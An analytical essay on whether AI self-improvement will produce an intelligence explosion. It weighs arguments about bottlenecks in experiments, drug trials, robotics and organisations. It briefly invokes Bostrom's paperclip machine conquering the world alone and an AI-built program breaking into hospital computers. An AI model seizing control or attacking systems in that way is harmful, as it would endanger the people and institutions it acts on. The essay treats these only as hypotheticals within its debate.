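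*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, placed superintelligence around the end of 2027. Mowshowitz estimates that the acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of that timeline. Progress in 2025 was behind it, so one year of data can change the comparison a good deal.

Naam expects AI to progress far faster than nearly any other technology, but he does not expect a sudden explosion soon. He and the AI Futures Project could therefore agree on most of what AI will be able to do next spring and still disagree about what will happen after that.

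Many of the signs people watch for would not settle whether improvement speeds up improvement. In *The five most important debates in AI right now*, Lee and Thompson (2026) list what would have to be true for recursive self-improvement to be near. AI would have to keep getting better and faster at writing code, move from narrow tasks to open-ended ones, and take over more of engineers' work with no loss of quality. Researchers would also have to rate its work above that of the best human coders. All of this could happen with $r$ at 0.5, because these conditions concern whether AI can do the research, not whether the research keeps producing gains.

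A better test would have a company's AI systems do research for a year using a fixed set of chips. Every month, the company would measure how much computation their newest method needed to train a model to a given score. If each halving of that amount came sooner than the last, the improvements would be enough to speed up further improvement, at least for now. If the halvings came later and later, the result would support Naam and Lambert. The company would have to keep out ideas from its other teams, or the result would include their work as well.

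A shorter version would give two teams the same chips and the same starting model, but let one use this year's AI and the other last year's. The difference in their progress would measure the relationship that METR's economists find most uncertain. It would take several comparisons, with successive generations of AI, to show whether the advantage was growing faster than the problems were getting harder. Anthropic may already have some of the necessary figures, since METR saw the company's estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them.

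## The assumption that thinking is what limits change in the world

If AI took over AI research and each round of improvement came sooner than the last, a company would own software in a data centre that was far better at research than any person. In the singularity argument, people then cure most diseases and rebuild industry within a few years. That step assumes that such changes are slow mainly because thinking is hard. If they are held up mostly by experiments, factories or people's habits, much more intelligence could change surprisingly little.

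### Intelligence outside the head

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued against this assumption in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the essay's main passages and replies to them.

1. What a mind can do depends on its body, tools, surroundings and culture as well as on its brain.
2. At present, people's surroundings limit what they achieve more than their brains do.
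3. Most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. A scientist who makes a breakthrough relies on colleagues, computers, notation and centuries of earlier work.
4. Civilisation has been improving itself for a long time, and the result has been roughly linear progress.
5. So a better brain, whether human or artificial, wouldn't set off an explosion.

Chiang made a similar case in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (New Yorker, March 2021). According to de Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, Chiang thinks that recursive self-improvement takes place in human civilisation as a whole, not in individuals. Our brains are much the same as they were in 1700, but we can solve problems that defeated everyone then because of what other people have since discovered and built. De Vries mostly agrees, but would add that computers won't make themselves smarter if "left to their own devices".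 The qualification is important because AI systems can join the civilisation that improves itself, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that they already have.

Crivello rejects the fourth premise because world output per person has grown exponentially over the past five centuries. This disagreement may not matter much, since progress can look linear on one measure and exponential on another, as with chess ratings. A more serious problem is that civilisation's self-improvement has so far depended on people, who take about twenty years to raise and can't be copied. Its past speed is therefore weak evidence of how fast improvement would be if the best researcher could be copied a million times overnight.

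Chollet also points out that none of the billions of human brains has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself. But people build AI systems in large teams rather than alone, and AI systems could do the same.

Crivello cites Einstein, who worked out special relativity as a patent clerk while many professors had more time, more books and better company. Aaronson adds Newton and von Neumann. These cases show that a rare mind can make a large difference, but Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect also used measurements that other people had already made. Thinking was the limit in 1905 partly because the evidence already existed and no one had made sense of it. The mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 were similar, since a proof needs no new measurements.

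More intelligence helps less when somebody still has to go out and collect the facts, and in some cases nobody can collect enough of them. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk to AI researchers in Seoul, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University gives the example of forecasting the weather precisely a year ahead. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting measurements keep growing. If an error $\varepsilon$ doubles every $\tau$ days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $\Delta$, the forecast lasts

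$$t = \tau \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

days. Suppose that errors double every two days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would then extend the forecast by only twenty days, and extending it by a year would take measurements about $10^{55}$ times as accurate. A superintelligence couldn't reason its way around this.

Narayanan thinks that a surprising number of tasks are like this and that people are already close to the limit. He may be right about the number of tasks, but people are poor judges of how close they are to the limit. Go players had centuries to find the best moves, yet AlphaGo Zero played far better than they did after three days of training.

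### Mines, power grids and the work between tasks

Stinson points out that, besides intelligence, Bostrom's paperclip machine would need mines, ports, roads, well-maintained factories, server farms and a power grid. To do without people, it would have to automate every link in the supply chain, including cobalt mining. It would also need software updates, which can fail. In Chiang's novella, the artificial beings called digients suffer when people abandon the virtual world they were designed for and their code won't run on its replacement.

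This is a good argument against the idea that a machine could conquer the world by itself. It's weaker against the idea that AI will transform the world quickly, because many people want to help. Companies already dig the mines and build the power stations that AI needs, for profit. But AI would still get its cobalt and electricity only as fast as people and equipment could supply them.

Office work has bottlenecks too. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it in a form that someone can take responsibility for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work, so even if AI did it instantly, engineers would finish projects only 1.5 times as fast. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan observes that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers.

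He expects other kinds of mental work to go the same way. Once people understand a job well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI. They are left with the "interstitial tasks", the work between the tasks, which is hard to define but essential. For example, someone has to notice that two departments want different things, or decide that a finished report answers the wrong question. Even if AI could do every definable task, the work would still have to wait for people to do the rest.

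Narayanan also thinks that organisations will need decades to rearrange themselves around AI. When electricity arrived, factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and left everything else as it was, which didn't work well. They needed about forty years to redesign factories around motors that could go anywhere on the floor, and to change how they hired and trained workers.

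The electric factory is a useful comparison, but AI, unlike a motor, can help with the redesign. A new company could also organise itself around AI from its first day and take customers from the old ones. Some of the work between tasks may stay with people by choice. Narayanan wants people to keep it so that they stay in control, which is a good reason, but a company in a hurry might still give that work to AI.

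### A new drug, stage by stage

Medicine is the usual example of what a superintelligence would do for us, and the drug rentosertib shows the stages of drug development well. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for the last tests before human trials. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the usual time as three to five years.

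The later stages have been slower. The table combines these papers with AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which follows such drugs through human trials.

| Stage | Rentosertib | What more thought can do | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | About 18 months | Suggest targets and molecules, and rule out bad ones | Chemists to make the molecules, cells and animals to react |
| Phase 1, safety and dose | 78 healthy people | Choose doses, predict some dangers | Volunteers' bodies |
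| Phase 2a, first signs of benefit | 71 patients, 12 weeks | Choose suitable patients and measurements | Patients' lungs to change |
| Phase 3, proof of benefit | About 320 patients, one year each; results expected October 2029 | Design the trial, find patients sooner | A year of treatment for every patient |
| Approval | Not yet | Prepare and check the application | Officials to decide |

Fifteen months passed between the publication of the phase 2a results in June 2025 and the first phase 3 dose in September 2026, almost as long as the drug's entire discovery took. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, says a typical drug takes up to 15 years in total. If discovery takes five of those 15 years, the other ten would remain even if discovery were instant.

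Some of this waiting is avoidable, though. Each patient in phase 3 takes the drug for one year, but the trial will last about three. Much of the other two years is presumably spent finding patients and processing results. With more hospitals and better organisation, the same trial might take little more than half as long. So thinking can shorten clinical trials somewhat too, if people act on it.

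AI could help more by picking better drugs. By the US regulator's figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those pass phase 3, so only 6% or 7% pass all three. If AI could double the share that pass phase 2, twice as many drugs would reach patients. Each trial would take as long as before, so the first of these drugs wouldn't arrive any sooner, but the extra medicines would make a noticeable difference to the world.

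The evidence that AI can do this is still thin. Bilodeau reports that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1, but the advantage may not last into later trials. Verge Genomics' AI-discovered drug for the nerve disease ALS failed in an early trial. In rentosertib's phase 2a trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that the trial split its 71 patients into four equal groups, so each average comes from about 18 people.

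More thought can't replace testing on patients when a drug's harms are rare. Suppose a drug injures one person in a thousand in a way nobody can predict. Even if all 320 people in a trial took it, there would be a 73% chance of seeing no injuries. A perfect simulation of the human body would solve this, but somebody would have to test the simulation on people before a regulator trusted it.

Regulators could also use AI to read applications faster, but Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among senior staff at the US Food and Drug Administration has left the pace of its AI plans uncertain. As of October 2026, the agency had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug.

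### A century in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that drug trials are slow, but argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI would probably still compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimated that AI's research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because each year the same work took about a tenth of the computation and the computation available grew 2.5-fold. Once AI matches all human researchers combined, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

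They calculate that a century of progress in ten years would take a 600-fold increase in effort. A simple model shows where a number of that size comes from. Suppose that technology depends on all the research anyone has ever done, and that yearly effort has always grown by 4%. The total so far is then worth 25 years of effort at today's level. Another century would multiply it by $e^{4} \approx 55$, which means adding 1,340 years' worth. To fit that into a decade, effort has to grow at a rate $g$ such that

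$$\int_0^{10} e^{gt}\,dt = \frac{e^{10g}-1}{g} \approx 1340$$

This gives $g \approx 0.68$, so effort would almost double every year and be about 900 times as high after a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own model is more detailed, and even in their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

They reply to the objection about slow experiments that progress is an average over many fields, so a century's worth of progress overall would still be possible with medicine and particle physics at a standstill, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. AI researchers could also get more out of old data. And if experiments were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of thought to designing each one. To be safe, they raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, which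 their forecasts still easily exceed.

The point about averages is correct but proves less than it seems to. In 2026 mathematics may have had several decades of progress in six months, but most people's lives went on as before. A new medicine needs a target, a molecule and a trial, so faster progress on the first two doesn't make up for a slow trial.

The extra allowance also assumes that enough thought can always make up for missing experiments. If research instead needs thought and experiments in fixed proportions, a 10,000-fold increase in thought achieves no more than a tenfold one once experiments are the limit. Most fields probably fall between these two extremes. MacAskill and Moorhouse are likely right that research that runs on computers will speed up greatly, but their figure of a century's progress in a decade depends on how much laboratory research speeds up too, and nobody has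 measured that.

### Robots that build robots

MacAskill and Moorhouse's other answer is that machines could take over the physical work as well. At present, people have to operate the machines, and the number of people grows slowly, which limits how much adding machines can speed up economic growth. If AI and skilled robots could replace nearly all human labour, factories could build robots that build more factories and power stations. They call this an *industrial explosion*, and think output might double every few years or even every few months. Some of the new factories would make chips, which would allow still more AI.

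In March 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. At the end of 2026, AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, but no robot can do LeCun's dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen. The best success rate of V-JEPA 2's robot arms is 80%. If a robot succeeded at each step at that rate, it would finish a twenty-step job about 1% of the time. To finish the job 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.5% of the time.

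MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to design workplaces around specialised robots in the long run, so a better test than a kitchen is whether a factory can make, install and repair most of its own machines without human hands. No factory can do that yet, though robots already weld car bodies reliably because every body arrives in the same position.

Cost is the other barrier. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that robots will get cheaper the way solar panels did. The price of solar panels fell more than 200-fold while the total installed grew more than 100,000-fold, a fall of about 27% for each doubling. At that rate, making robots ten times cheaper would take a little over seven doublings, so the total number ever built would have to grow about 150-fold. People would have to do much of that building. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and expect a fairly gradual start, though they think AI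 could speed it up by designing the robots and directing the workers.

The state of robotics doesn't refute them, because they made no prediction for 2026 and better AI may well solve the problem of robot control. But it means the technology explosion would have to begin without the industrial one. For some years at least, a superintelligence would depend on the people and machines that already exist.

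### Speed, size and direction

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), Dan Williams sympathises with many of these doubts but thinks sceptics make too much of them. He argues that the doubts show at most that self-improvement will be slower than enthusiasts expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual, and that the best of them don't challenge the direction of change enthusiasts predict. Richard Ngo, quoted in *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), likewise expects people preparing for an explosion within a few years to turn out "directionally correct".

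This fits Narayanan, who compares AI to the industrial revolution but expects the change to take decades. It fits Chollet less well. He thought an intelligence explosion was impossible, though he expected civilisation to keep getting more intelligent with AI's help.

Speed still matters a great deal, because two forecasts can agree on the direction of change but differ on whether anyone will have time to think. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, the twentieth century happens ten times as fast, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

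In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), also from November, Noah Smith writes that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion, because steady progress could lead to equally capable machines a few years later.

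How much those years matter depends on what people use the machines for. Suppose an explosion would produce a drug candidate in 2028 and steady progress would produce it in 2032. If trials and approval took eight years either way, patients would get the drug in 2036 or 2040, and few of them would care whether there had been an explosion. But a program that breaks into hospital computers needs no trials or factory. If an explosion produced one in 2028 instead of 2032, hospitals would have four fewer years to repair their systems.
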